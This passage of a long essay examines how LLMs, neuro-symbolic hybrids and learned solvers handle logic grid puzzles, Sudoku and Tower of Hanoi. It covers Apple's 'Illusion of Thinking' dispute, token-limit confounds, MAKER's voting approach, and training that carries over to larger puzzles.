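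Lin and colleagues' formulas for this puzzle needed an extra constraint to keep the cook out of house 3. The exact cover version doesn't need one, because its function for "directly to the left" produces no option that puts the cook there. The programmer has to get such facts right only once, and the model doesn't have to supply them for each puzzle.

### How a wrong translation can pass

NeuralExactCover first compares the number of calls with the number of clues and asks the model to correct any mismatch. If the numbers agree, it runs the solver. If the solver finds no solution, the system reports that the constraints conflict. If the solver finds several, the system reports that the constraints are too loose. In both cases, the system shows the model its earlier calls and asks it to change at least one, without saying which is wrong. If the solver finds exactly one solution, NeuralExactCover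 returns that grid.

These rules work because every logic grid puzzle has exactly one solution. But a wrong translation can also have exactly one solution, as happens with some single mistakes in the three-house puzzle.

| Mistake in the translation | Grids that fit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Clue 5 becomes "Arnold drinks milk" | 0 | The model tries again |
| Clue 6 loses its "not" | 2 | The model tries again |
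| Clue 1 loses its "not" | 1 | The system returns a wrong grid |
| Clue 3 loses its "not" | 1 | The system returns a wrong grid |

If the model overlooks the "not" in clue 1, it puts Arnold in house 1. The only grid that fits then gives him the water and puts Peter in house 2 with the tea. Four of the grid's nine cells are wrong, but it satisfies all six constraints that the solver received. A second model could catch the error by comparing the grid with the English text, or the system could translate the puzzle twice and compare the results. Skaisgiris and colleagues did neither.

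An example from their failure analysis shows how hard such errors can be to detect. One two-house puzzle lists a cat both as a pet (cat or dog) and as an animal (horse or cat). A clue puts the pop fan directly to the left of "the person who has a cat". This referred to the pet, but the model chose the animal. Skaisgiris and colleagues write that the model's calls contradicted one another, so the solver returned nothing. However, the five calls they print have exactly one solution, so the missing answer must have had another cause. In that solution Eric has the pet cat and the horse, and Arnold has the dog and the other cat, the reverse of the official answer. Both readings of the clue give a complete and consistent grid, so a solver cannot determine which one was intended.

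### Scores with and without a solver

Skaisgiris and colleagues ran several open models alone and with each of three hybrid systems: Logic.py, NeuralExactCover and a version of Logic-LM that they adapted to these puzzles without a feedback step. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B Instruct. The last column covers ZebraExtreme, their set of larger puzzles with up to eight houses and ten attributes.

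| Method | ZebraLogic | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large | ZebraExtreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70.9 | 99.4 | 95.7 | 55.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Logic-LM | 83.0 | 95.3 | 87.1 | 74.5 | 66.0 | 6.8 |
| Logic.py | 87.5 | 95.9 | 88.6 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| NeuralExactCover, no feedback | 92.7 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 91.5 | 85.5 | 43.8 |
| NeuralExactCover with feedback | 95.0 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 88.5 | 46.8 |

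*Puzzle accuracy in per cent.*

NeuralExactCover achieved the best ZebraLogic score, 97.9%, with Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Devstral reached the same score without feedback. Weaker translators gained more from feedback, which raised gpt-oss-20b, for example, from 69.4% to 84.7%.

Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, which has about ten times as many parameters as Devstral, has a reported score of 97.3% without a solver. On puzzles of ZebraLogic's sizes, the hybrid therefore solves only about six more per 1,000 than the best models without a solver, though it uses a much smaller network.

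The advantage is clearer on ZebraExtreme. With NeuralExactCover, gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% of the puzzles. It solved 40.5% with Logic-LM, 36.5% with Logic.py and none on its own. Devstral, the best translator on ZebraLogic, solved 60% with NeuralExactCover. Skaisgiris and colleagues tested only models with 20 to 30 billion parameters on these puzzles. They also report gains of more than 43 points over Logic.py in each of the set's two size groups, but the averages imply that the groups contained different puzzles for the two systems, so only the overall scores are comparable.

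On ZebraLogic, Logic.py scored higher than NeuralExactCover with three of the five models in the main comparison, including gpt-oss-20b (93.5% against 84.7%), probably because a limit of 4,096 tokens per call cut some of NeuralExactCover's translations short. Larger puzzles also take longer to translate, presumably because more clues require more text. The running time of gpt-oss-20b rose about tenfold from the smallest puzzles to the largest, while the number of possible assignments rose from 4 to 10^46.

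### Where plain models do better

A hybrid needs a model that can translate reliably, and very small models can't. Skaisgiris and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of six sizes.

| Parameters | Alone | With Logic.py | With NeuralExactCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 44.6 | 0.8 | 28.1 |
| 4 billion | 52.7 | 68.0 | 84.9 |
| 8 billion | 51.8 | 74.3 | 88.3 |
| 14 billion | 56.9 | 83.5 | 94.4 |
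| 30 billion | 54.2 | 93.3 | 95.6 |

*Puzzle accuracy on ZebraLogic in per cent. NeuralExactCover includes feedback.*

The smallest model solved 241 of the 1,000 puzzles on its own and 22 with NeuralExactCover. It could solve some two-house puzzles but seldom produced a full set of correct calls.

Even capable models often do better alone on small puzzles. All ten Qwen3 variants in the study solved more of the Small group without NeuralExactCover than with it. The difference was minor for Qwen3-30B Instruct (318 puzzles against 315, out of 320) but large for Qwen3-4B Instruct (313 against 263). But gpt-oss-20b improved from 90.9% to 99.7% on the same group with NeuralExactCover.

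Hybrids fail on small puzzles for reasons that have little to do with logic. Of Devstral's 21 failures on ZebraLogic, eight were in the Small group and only one in the Medium group. In six of the 21, the model produced no calls. In ten, it invented something or left something out, such as the call that sets up the puzzle. Two came from ambiguous clues. In the last three, the solver found the right grid, but the system lost part of it when converting the output. One of those puzzles used "red" as both a hair colour and a favourite colour, and the final grid was missing a red.

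A model working alone can still solve a two-house puzzle after a formatting error, but a missing call can stop a solver completely. Translating the puzzle for a solver is worthwhile once the search is hard enough, which for most models in these tests happened somewhere between the Small and Large groups.

### A network that learns a solver's deductions

The systems above keep the network and the solver separate. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network, the Lattice Deduction Transformer (LDT), to make the solver's deductions. LDT has 800,000 parameters, about 1/30,000 as many as Devstral, and takes puzzles as grids rather than English text.

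For Sudoku, the LDT keeps a table of the digits still possible in each of the 81 cells. A table of this kind is an element of a lattice, a mathematical structure that here orders states of knowledge from "anything is possible" to "contradiction". Solving a puzzle repeats these steps:

1. The network reads the table and estimates, for every remaining digit in every cell, how likely it is to be still possible.
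2. The program deletes each digit with an estimate below about 0.1. A deleted digit cannot return during the same attempt.
3. If a cell has no digits left, or a separate output of the network signals a contradiction, the program abandons the attempt and starts again from the original puzzle.
4. If every cell has one digit left, the program returns the grid. Otherwise it picks an undecided cell at random, fills in the digit that the network rates highest, and returns to step 1.

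Z3 works through a similar cycle of deduction, guess and conflict, but it records what caused each conflict. The LDT keeps no information from a failed attempt and compensates by running 64 attempts in parallel.

Davis and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles in 13 minutes on one Nvidia chip. They gave it solutions but no rules, and enlarged the training set by relabelling digits and rotating or reflecting the grids. The penalty for deleting a correct digit was eight times the penalty for keeping a wrong one, because a solver can recover from a missed deduction but not from a false one.

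The LDT solved 99.988% of the 422,786 puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme within 1,000 rounds of search and 99.999% within 10,000. Leading LLMs solved 44% to 68% of the puzzles in this collection of especially hard Sudokus in October 2026. Three copies of the LDT network gave a total of four wrong answers in 1.27 million evaluations. In the other failures, the search ran out of rounds and returned nothing.

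Search contributes much of this accuracy. Davis and colleagues trained an ordinary language model, with about a thousand times as many parameters as the LDT, to write out Sudoku-Extreme solutions directly. It solved none of 256 test puzzles. Better deductions reduce the search needed. Training the LDT for 4,000 steps instead of 1,000 cut the median number of network passes per puzzle from 1,142 to 162.

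In further experiments, passing the network's hidden activations from one step to the next, along with the explicit table, lowered accuracy by 25 points, and a dedicated hidden scratchpad lowered it by 55. A version without the separate contradiction signal returned wrong grids for 300 of 409 puzzles. Transformers can therefore learn to make nearly faultless deductions when a program records what is settled and the network has learned to detect dead ends.

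However, the learned deductions do not hold at every size. Davis and colleagues trained the LDT on Snowflake Sudoku, where a puzzle of order n has n joined hexagons of six cells each. The training puzzles had orders 4 to 6, so at most 36 cells.

| Order of test puzzle | Cells | Solved | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42 | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 48 | 93.9 | 6.1 |
| 9 | 54 | 78.4 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 60 | 50.0 | 30.9 |

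*Per cent of puzzles. In the remaining cases the search ran out of rounds.*

At order 10, the LDT solved fewer puzzles and often failed to detect its mistakes, and about 38% of the answers it returned were wrong. Training on orders 6 to 8 instead raised the order-10 score to 98.9%, so the network could learn the deductions for larger puzzles when its training puzzles were closer in size. An exact solver applies the same rules at 60 cells as at 24 and never returns a grid that breaks them.

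### Problems that resist formal statement

Logic grid puzzles are unusually easy to formalize. Skaisgiris and colleagues needed only eight types of clue, and because each puzzle was guaranteed to have a single solution, they could infer that a translation was probably wrong if it produced none or several. Most practical problems have no such guarantee. A school timetable may have thousands of valid solutions or none, so neither result would show that the model had misread a requirement.

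Ordinary language also leaves out facts that readers supply. The worked example in NeuralExactCover's instructions describes three pets and their breeds, toys and colours. Its four clues, taken literally, allow 48 grids, including some in which the labrador is a bird. A reader who knows that a labrador is a dog and a Siamese is a cat can narrow these to four. This does no harm in an example that only demonstrates the format, but in a real problem someone would have to state every such fact for the solver.

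For some tasks, a formal version may not exist. In *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems*, Goedecke (2026) describes a user who asked an AI coding agent for a tool that flags contradictions between stored notes. The agent spent weeks on a system that turned the notes into logical statements and compared them with a solver. It never worked, because no formal method can determine whether any two ordinary sentences express the same proposition. Goedecke argues that the agent could have simply asked an LLM to look for contradictions. That would not guarantee a correct result, but neither would the solver, since its input would have depended on the same uncertain reading of the sentences.

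The LDT has a related limit. Each visual puzzle in ARC-AGI has its own rules, which the solver must infer from a few examples. A direct adaptation of the LDT solved about 36% of the puzzles, and more search didn't help because the network could no longer distinguish good guesses from bad ones.

### Marcus's argument and the question of what counts as a hybrid

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a prominent advocate of hybrid systems. His October 2023 post *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses a network with two billion parameters, trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It multiplied five-digit numbers correctly 85% of the time, while a pocket calculator is always right. Marcus concluded that such networks generalize from similar examples and never learn the procedure, and that a hybrid might work.

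Belle and Marcus (2026) argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that LLMs often falter when the names or symbols in a problem change, although logical reasoning should not depend on them. Neural networks can also produce outputs that violate known constraints, which is dangerous in safety-critical uses. Belle and Marcus therefore consider neural-symbolic hybrids probably necessary for reliable AI, though not sufficient.

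In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus also cites a Tufts University study in which a robot had to solve a version of Tower of Hanoi with blocks. A hybrid system with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen before, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural models failed completely. Marcus adds that the hybrid was built for this one task and that such systems are not a cure-all.

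The argument is harder to assess for general models that use tools. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus attributes the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to the conventional program around the model, which includes nested if–then rules with 486 branch points. On this view, any model that runs code is using symbolic AI, but Belle and Marcus leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver.

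To solve a logic puzzle with a SAT solver, the model only has to state the problem. With a Python interpreter, it also has to choose a search method or know of a solver it can call. A very broad definition of "hybrid" would also erase the difference between the hybrid argument and the training argument. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a symbolic program to check every answer during training, so a network trained that way would count as a hybrid even if it later solved puzzles without a program. To explain why LLMs fail at large puzzles, it is more useful to ask which component does the search when the system answers.

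### What Lean contributed to the Riemann proof

The same question arises with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had confirmed it. The proof has no version written for human readers, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts its length at about 60,000 pages.

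Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but attributes much of it to symbolic tools and human guidance. Claude and Alpöge relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics built by people over years. He also argues that Alpöge's direction over several months was essential and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. The method may not carry over to medicine, business or robotics, because formal checking is much harder outside mathematics.

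In NeuralExactCover, the model states the problem and the solver finds the answer. In the Riemann proof, however, mathematicians already knew the statement, Claude and Alpöge found the argument, and Lean only checked it. The proof is therefore weak evidence that a symbolic solver should do the search, but much better evidence for the value of exact checking. If a model wrote a chain of millions of steps unchecked, the chain would almost certainly contain errors. A checker exposes each faulty step so that the model can repair it before going on.

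Exact checking doesn't remove the problem of translation, although the problem is much smaller in mathematics. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Mathematicians can do this for the Riemann hypothesis by reading a few lines. In a logic grid puzzle, the formal statement is as long as the list of clues, so checking it by hand would take about as much work as translating it.

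People who credit the neural model can reply that Lean and mathlib existed for years without producing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that by 2026 the models had improved the most. The Qwen3 results support a similar argument for puzzles. NeuralExactCover used the same solver with every model, and its score rose from 2.2% to 95.6% as the network grew. But the largest network solved only 54.2% of the puzzles on its own under the study's token limit, so the score also depended on the solver.

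## Whether the collapse comes from puzzle size or from the test conditions

Test conditions, such as the token limit in that study, can also lower scores as puzzles grow. A model may fail because the puzzle is too large for it to solve, because the answer no longer fits the space allowed, or because the puzzle has no solution. Researchers argued over these explanations in the summer of 2025, after Apple published a paper claiming that reasoning models collapse beyond a certain difficulty. The paper didn't use logic grid puzzles, but the objections to it also apply to some ZebraLogic scores.

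### Apple's four puzzles

Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple wanted puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time under fixed rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* uses four:

- Tower of Hanoi: the solver moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time and never a larger one onto a smaller one, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: n red and n blue checkers stand in a line with one empty space between the colours. They must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
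- River Crossing: n actors and their n agents cross a river in a boat that holds k people. An actor may not be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a target arrangement and may only move the top block of a stack.

A program replayed every list of moves. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

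The researchers compared models that differ mainly in whether they reason at length. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its underlying network. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's output. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and the researchers ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size.

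### What the Apple researchers found

On the easiest puzzles, the models without thinking matched or beat the thinking models and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the thinking models did clearly better. On the hardest, every model scored near zero, even when the models without thinking were allowed extra attempts up to the same total number of tokens as the thinking models.

The number of moves at which accuracy collapsed varied a lot between puzzles. On Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. On River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, which take 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal move at about the fourth crossing. The Apple researchers suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them in training.

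Reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got harder, up to about the point where accuracy collapsed, and then became shorter. This drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Most answers were far below the token limit, so the Apple researchers interpreted the drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales.

"The Illusion of Thinking" examines every complete solution that Claude wrote while thinking. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On harder puzzles the right solution appeared late, and beyond the point where accuracy collapsed it never appeared.

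When the prompt included pseudocode for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. The researchers found this striking because following a method should take much less work than discovering one.

For Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models had trouble with execution. The evidence is weaker for Checker Jumping, because the pseudocode there is a general search that tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model that received it still had to find the solution.

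Gary Marcus welcomed the paper. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that even the latest reasoning models cannot reliably reason beyond what their training covered.

### Three failures behind one score

A puzzle score doesn't record why an answer was wrong. At least three different failures look the same:

| Failure | On Tower of Hanoi | On a logic grid puzzle |
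|---|---|---|
| Running out of room | The list of moves reaches the token limit or breaks off early | The reasoning reaches the limit before the model writes a grid |
| Carrying out a known procedure wrongly | The model states the right method, then moves the wrong disk or loses track of the pegs | The model rules out a house correctly, then forgets that it did so |
| Failing to find a solution | The model makes legal moves without getting closer to the goal | The model never makes the guess that would open up the puzzle |

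The remedy depends on why the model fails. A larger output budget helps only if the model runs out of room. A model that makes errors in carrying out a solution needs better checking or shorter steps, and one that cannot find a solution needs a better search method.

Tower of Hanoi mainly tests execution, because the method is well known and a simple rule determines every move. Logic grid puzzles also test search, so results on Hanoi only partly apply to them.

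### Whether the answers fit

Listing a Hanoi solution takes a lot of text. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, counted about 10 tokens per move, which gives the following lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10.5 million |

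The original version of Apple's paper included puzzles with 15 and 20 disks, which no model could have answered in 64,000 tokens. Twelve disks may also have been too many. Apple instructed the models to write the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking, and again in the final answer. Two copies of the 12-disk list take about 82,000 tokens.

The token limit does not explain the collapse at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes less than a twentieth of the 64,000 tokens allowed. Lawsen originally assumed that a model writes out the whole list again after every move, which would use up the tokens at six or seven disks and so seemed to explain the collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't work this way, and Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the real limit.

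Lawsen's revised explanation is that the models end their answers early rather than being cut off. Two informal replications support this. In one, quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*, Claude Sonnet stopped working through individual moves above about seven disks and instead stated the problem and the algorithm, then wrote out an answer. Token use peaked at around 9 to 11 disks across the models tested.

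*Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, an essay from June 2025, reports the other replication. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a manual solution would need too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4 often would not attempt ten disks.

This explains the shorter reasoning more simply than a fundamental limit does, at least on Tower of Hanoi. It doesn't extend easily to the other puzzles, because models also failed on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves, or a few hundred tokens.

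### Whether a short program counts as an answer

Lawsen also asked models for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

The result shows that the models knew the method. But programs for Tower of Hanoi are so common that a model can reproduce one from memory, and writing a program doesn't require keeping track of the disks. The Apple researchers give a similar reason for not allowing tools, comparing their test to a mathematics exam where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out.

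*Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* accepts that models may be unable to carry out thousands of steps by hand, but argues that this doesn't show they can't reason in general. It notes that a person asked for 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves would probably write a program too. But the ability to carry out many steps still matters for large logic puzzles, because a model without a solver has to do the search in its own text.

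Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the paper's writing. The Austin ML Journal Club (2025) later corrected its discussion of a rebuttal, apparently this one, because the rebuttal was satire, but the club kept its criticisms of Apple's experiment. Lawsen's calculations are easy to check, so their value doesn't depend on how seriously Lawsen meant them.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

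Critics also found that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds k people, a solution exists only if k is at least 4 or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1. Apple used a three-person boat for puzzles with four or more pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs had no solution. A model that correctly identified one of these puzzles as impossible would have scored zero on it.

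Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the river-crossing test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and running each one ten times. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of crossings work.

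The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model only has to notice a pattern and repeat it. With a boat for four, two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, over and over, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent, so no rule can be broken. With a boat for three, this pattern is impossible and the solver has to search.

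Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a River Crossing puzzle is. The retest also weakens Apple's evidence from the small puzzles. Apple used a two-person boat for two and three pairs, and Gemini had little trouble with that version, so the failure at three pairs was probably a weakness of the models Apple tested.

### What Apple changed

The Apple researchers revised *The Illusion of Thinking* and presented it at NeurIPS 2025. They added an appendix that responds to the main criticisms, and removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They wrote that six or more pairs need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle, but did not say outright that the River Crossing puzzles they had removed were impossible.

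The wording of *The Illusion of Thinking* also changed. The abstract on Apple's website refers to "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", while the conference version drops "crucial" and "true". Both versions make the same main claim, that the models collapse beyond a certain complexity.

Their best argument against the output limit is that the first mistake comes early. With ten disks, models typically went wrong within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves, and with eight disks at around move 40 of 255, both too early for lack of space to be the cause.

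These figures are also evidence against random errors building up at a constant rate. A solver that makes one mistake in 40 moves would finish the 31 moves for five disks only about 46% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk puzzles almost perfectly. It must have made more mistakes per move on larger puzzles. With 12 disks it sometimes went wrong before move 50, although it got past move 100 with ten. That would make sense if Claude stopped working through the moves on large puzzles, as the replications found.

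The researchers also tested whether models fail because they pick each token partly at random, which gives them many chances to pick a bad one in a long list. With random sampling, DeepSeek-R1 had solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. When it always chose the most probable token, it solved none with eight. Randomness therefore didn't cause the collapse. But the most probable token can also be wrong, so the test doesn't rule out that mistakes accumulate over a long answer.

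Lawsen's criticism of the Blocks World test got no reply. The original prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, which is NP-hard to find, while the checking program accepted any valid sequence. Models may therefore have attempted a harder task than the one Apple scored. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest sequence, but the researchers don't mention the change in the appendix or say there whether they ran the test again.

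### Hanoi in short stages

If models fail at Tower of Hanoi because the list of moves is too long, they should do better when they can write it in pieces. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each new request from the position the previous one had reached. They ran ten trials for each puzzle size from three to ten disks.

Gemini still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks, so the length of a single answer wasn't the main obstacle. The researchers concluded that output limits explain part of Apple's result and that the models also have real weaknesses. They tested only one model and ran few trials.

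They then had two copies of the model take turns and share a record of the moves. This setup did worse, with problems starting at four disks. In most trials the pair made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, even though the puzzle has a well-known solution method.

### A million moves, one at a time

Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the same puzzle into single moves. Their system, MAKER, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model with no reasoning training. Each move works as follows:

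1. The model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. It writes the next move and the position that results.
3. A program discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The program collects further answers until one of them has three more votes than any other.
5. The winning position goes into a new call, which sees nothing else of what came before.

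The voting makes a large difference. Suppose the model gets a single move right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the correct one wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run:

| Lead required | One error in 100 answers | One error in 1,000 answers |
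|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 0% | 0% |
| 2 votes | 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | over 99.9% |

*Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.*

The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle needs only a few more votes per move. Voting works less well when each answer contains many steps, because two such answers rarely match exactly. This may be one reason majority voting over complete grids raised GPT-4o's score on ZebraLogic by only about six points.

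The formula assumes that errors are independent, and mostly they were. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move was wrong both times. But some positions were harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter answers.

Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, whereas in Apple's experiment models made more errors per move on larger puzzles. The individual moves of a large Hanoi puzzle are evidently no harder than those of a small one. Writing a long answer in one go does get harder, either because the model loses track of the position or because it stops working out each move.

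MAKER succeeded where Gemini, working in short stages, had failed, probably because it gave the model more help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used Apple's standard prompts with small changes, and those prompts contain no strategy. MAKER's prompt included the previous move and a common Hanoi strategy, which alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. This left the model with little planning to do, and voting removed most of the remaining errors.

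The experiment tests only execution, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose the steps in advance and supplied the method. A conventional program also counted the votes and passed on the positions, so the result reflects the whole system and not just the model.

A logic grid puzzle would be harder to split up this way. Several correct deductions are often possible at each step, so correct answers might not match and the votes would be divided. When deduction runs out, the solver has to guess, and voting can't show which guess is true. The system would also have to record what depends on each guess. *LEAD* (2026) partly separates these problems on Hanoi and Checker Jumping by having models report both the move and the new position, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a good move with a wrongly recorded result.

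### Token limits in the ZebraLogic comparisons

Output token limits clearly affect some published results on logic grid puzzles. Following Lin and colleagues, Skaisgiris and colleagues limited models that worked alone to 4,096 output tokens on ZebraLogic. That was enough for GPT-4o's short answers but is too low for reasoning models, since o1-preview's hidden reasoning alone had already exceeded it on average.

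The thinking version of Qwen3-30B shows the effect. With NeuralExactCover, it did better on the much larger puzzles of ZebraExtreme than on ZebraLogic:

| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large | ZebraLogic overall | ZebraExtreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 92.2 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| NeuralExactCover, no feedback | 69.7 | 23.9 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 30.2 | 54.5 |
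| NeuralExactCover with feedback | 87.5 | 36.8 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 39.4 | 60.3 |
| Logic.py | 87.8 | 91.1 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 86.5 | 11.5 |

*Puzzle accuracy in per cent.*

A system that can't solve any puzzle with six houses and six attributes shouldn't be able to solve more than half of those with seven or eight houses. The obvious difference is the larger output budget for ZebraExtreme. gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern, solving 8% of X-Large puzzles with NeuralExactCover and no feedback, but 75% of ZebraExtreme puzzles.

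However, the paper is inconsistent about its token limits. According to the main text, every method had 4,096 tokens per call on ZebraLogic and 30,720 on ZebraExtreme. According to the appendix, the 4,096 limit applied only to models working alone, while Logic.py and NeuralExactCover used each model's default maximum.

The scores fit the main text better. If NeuralExactCover had had plenty of room for its answers on ZebraLogic, its failure on every X-Large puzzle would be hard to explain. Its cell accuracy without feedback was 16.8%, about what one would expect if it had produced no grid for nearly all the unsolved puzzles, as typically happens when answers break off before the translation is complete.

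The appendix also lists no higher limit for models working alone on ZebraExtreme. They probably had one, because Qwen3-30B Thinking solved five of those puzzles even though it solved none of the smaller Large and X-Large ones.

The token limit also makes the hybrid systems harder to compare. Logic.py can restart the model up to five times, so it could use far more than 4,096 tokens per puzzle. With Qwen3-30B Thinking, Logic.py scored 86.5% on ZebraLogic, more than twice NeuralExactCover's score, but it fell far behind on ZebraExtreme, where NeuralExactCover had enough tokens to finish.

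Skaisgiris and colleagues didn't run the models alone on ZebraLogic with the larger token budget, so it isn't clear how many of the failures came from the token limit. A larger budget would surely have helped on some puzzles, but it wouldn't guarantee success, since gpt-oss-20b on its own ran out of tokens on every ZebraExtreme puzzle.

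## Whether training on small puzzles carries over to larger and different ones

A higher output limit gives a model more room to reason, but the model still needs a method that works on larger puzzles. Researchers can check whether it has one by training it on small puzzles and testing it on larger ones.

If models fail because they lack practice, training on small puzzles should teach them a method that also works on larger and related puzzles. If they instead learn only the sizes and formats in their training data, more training will raise the size at which they fail, but they will still fail on puzzles not much larger than those they trained on. That result would support the view that the limit lies in the models, and would strengthen the case for symbolic solvers, which apply the same rules at every size.

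Length generalisation is the ability to solve problems that need more steps than any seen in training. Researchers test it by training a model only on problems below a chosen number of steps, then testing it on problems above that number. Transfer between puzzle types is the ability to use what was learned on one type to solve another. Researchers test it by leaving one type out of the training, or by changing a puzzle's wording or rules while keeping its structure.

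Small errors accumulate over more steps, so a model can score lower on longer problems even if its method carries over. A drop to the guessing rate on slightly longer problems would need another explanation.

### Larger puzzles of the same kind

To test whether training carries over in *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate 40 types of mathematics and logic problems, including logic grid puzzles, at rising levels of complexity. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2.

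Before training, the model solved 30% of the logic grid puzzles. Training added 61 percentage points at the levels it covered and 53 points at level 3, which the model had not practised. This is good evidence for the training-gap explanation, because a small model with little practice learned something that worked on harder puzzles. However, the test went only one level beyond the training range.

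Accuracy rose less in other subjects. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the training levels and by 8 points at harder levels. On finding the greatest common divisor of two large numbers, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3%.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on programming by several of the same researchers, reported a similar decline. The team trained Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. After training only on basic problems, the model solved 70–85% of new basic problems, 50–75% of easy ones, 15–50% of medium ones and under 10% of hard ones. Some of the added difficulty came from faster balls or polygons with more sides, which a correct simulator should handle without change. The model had probably learned to write programs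 with errors that only harder cases exposed.

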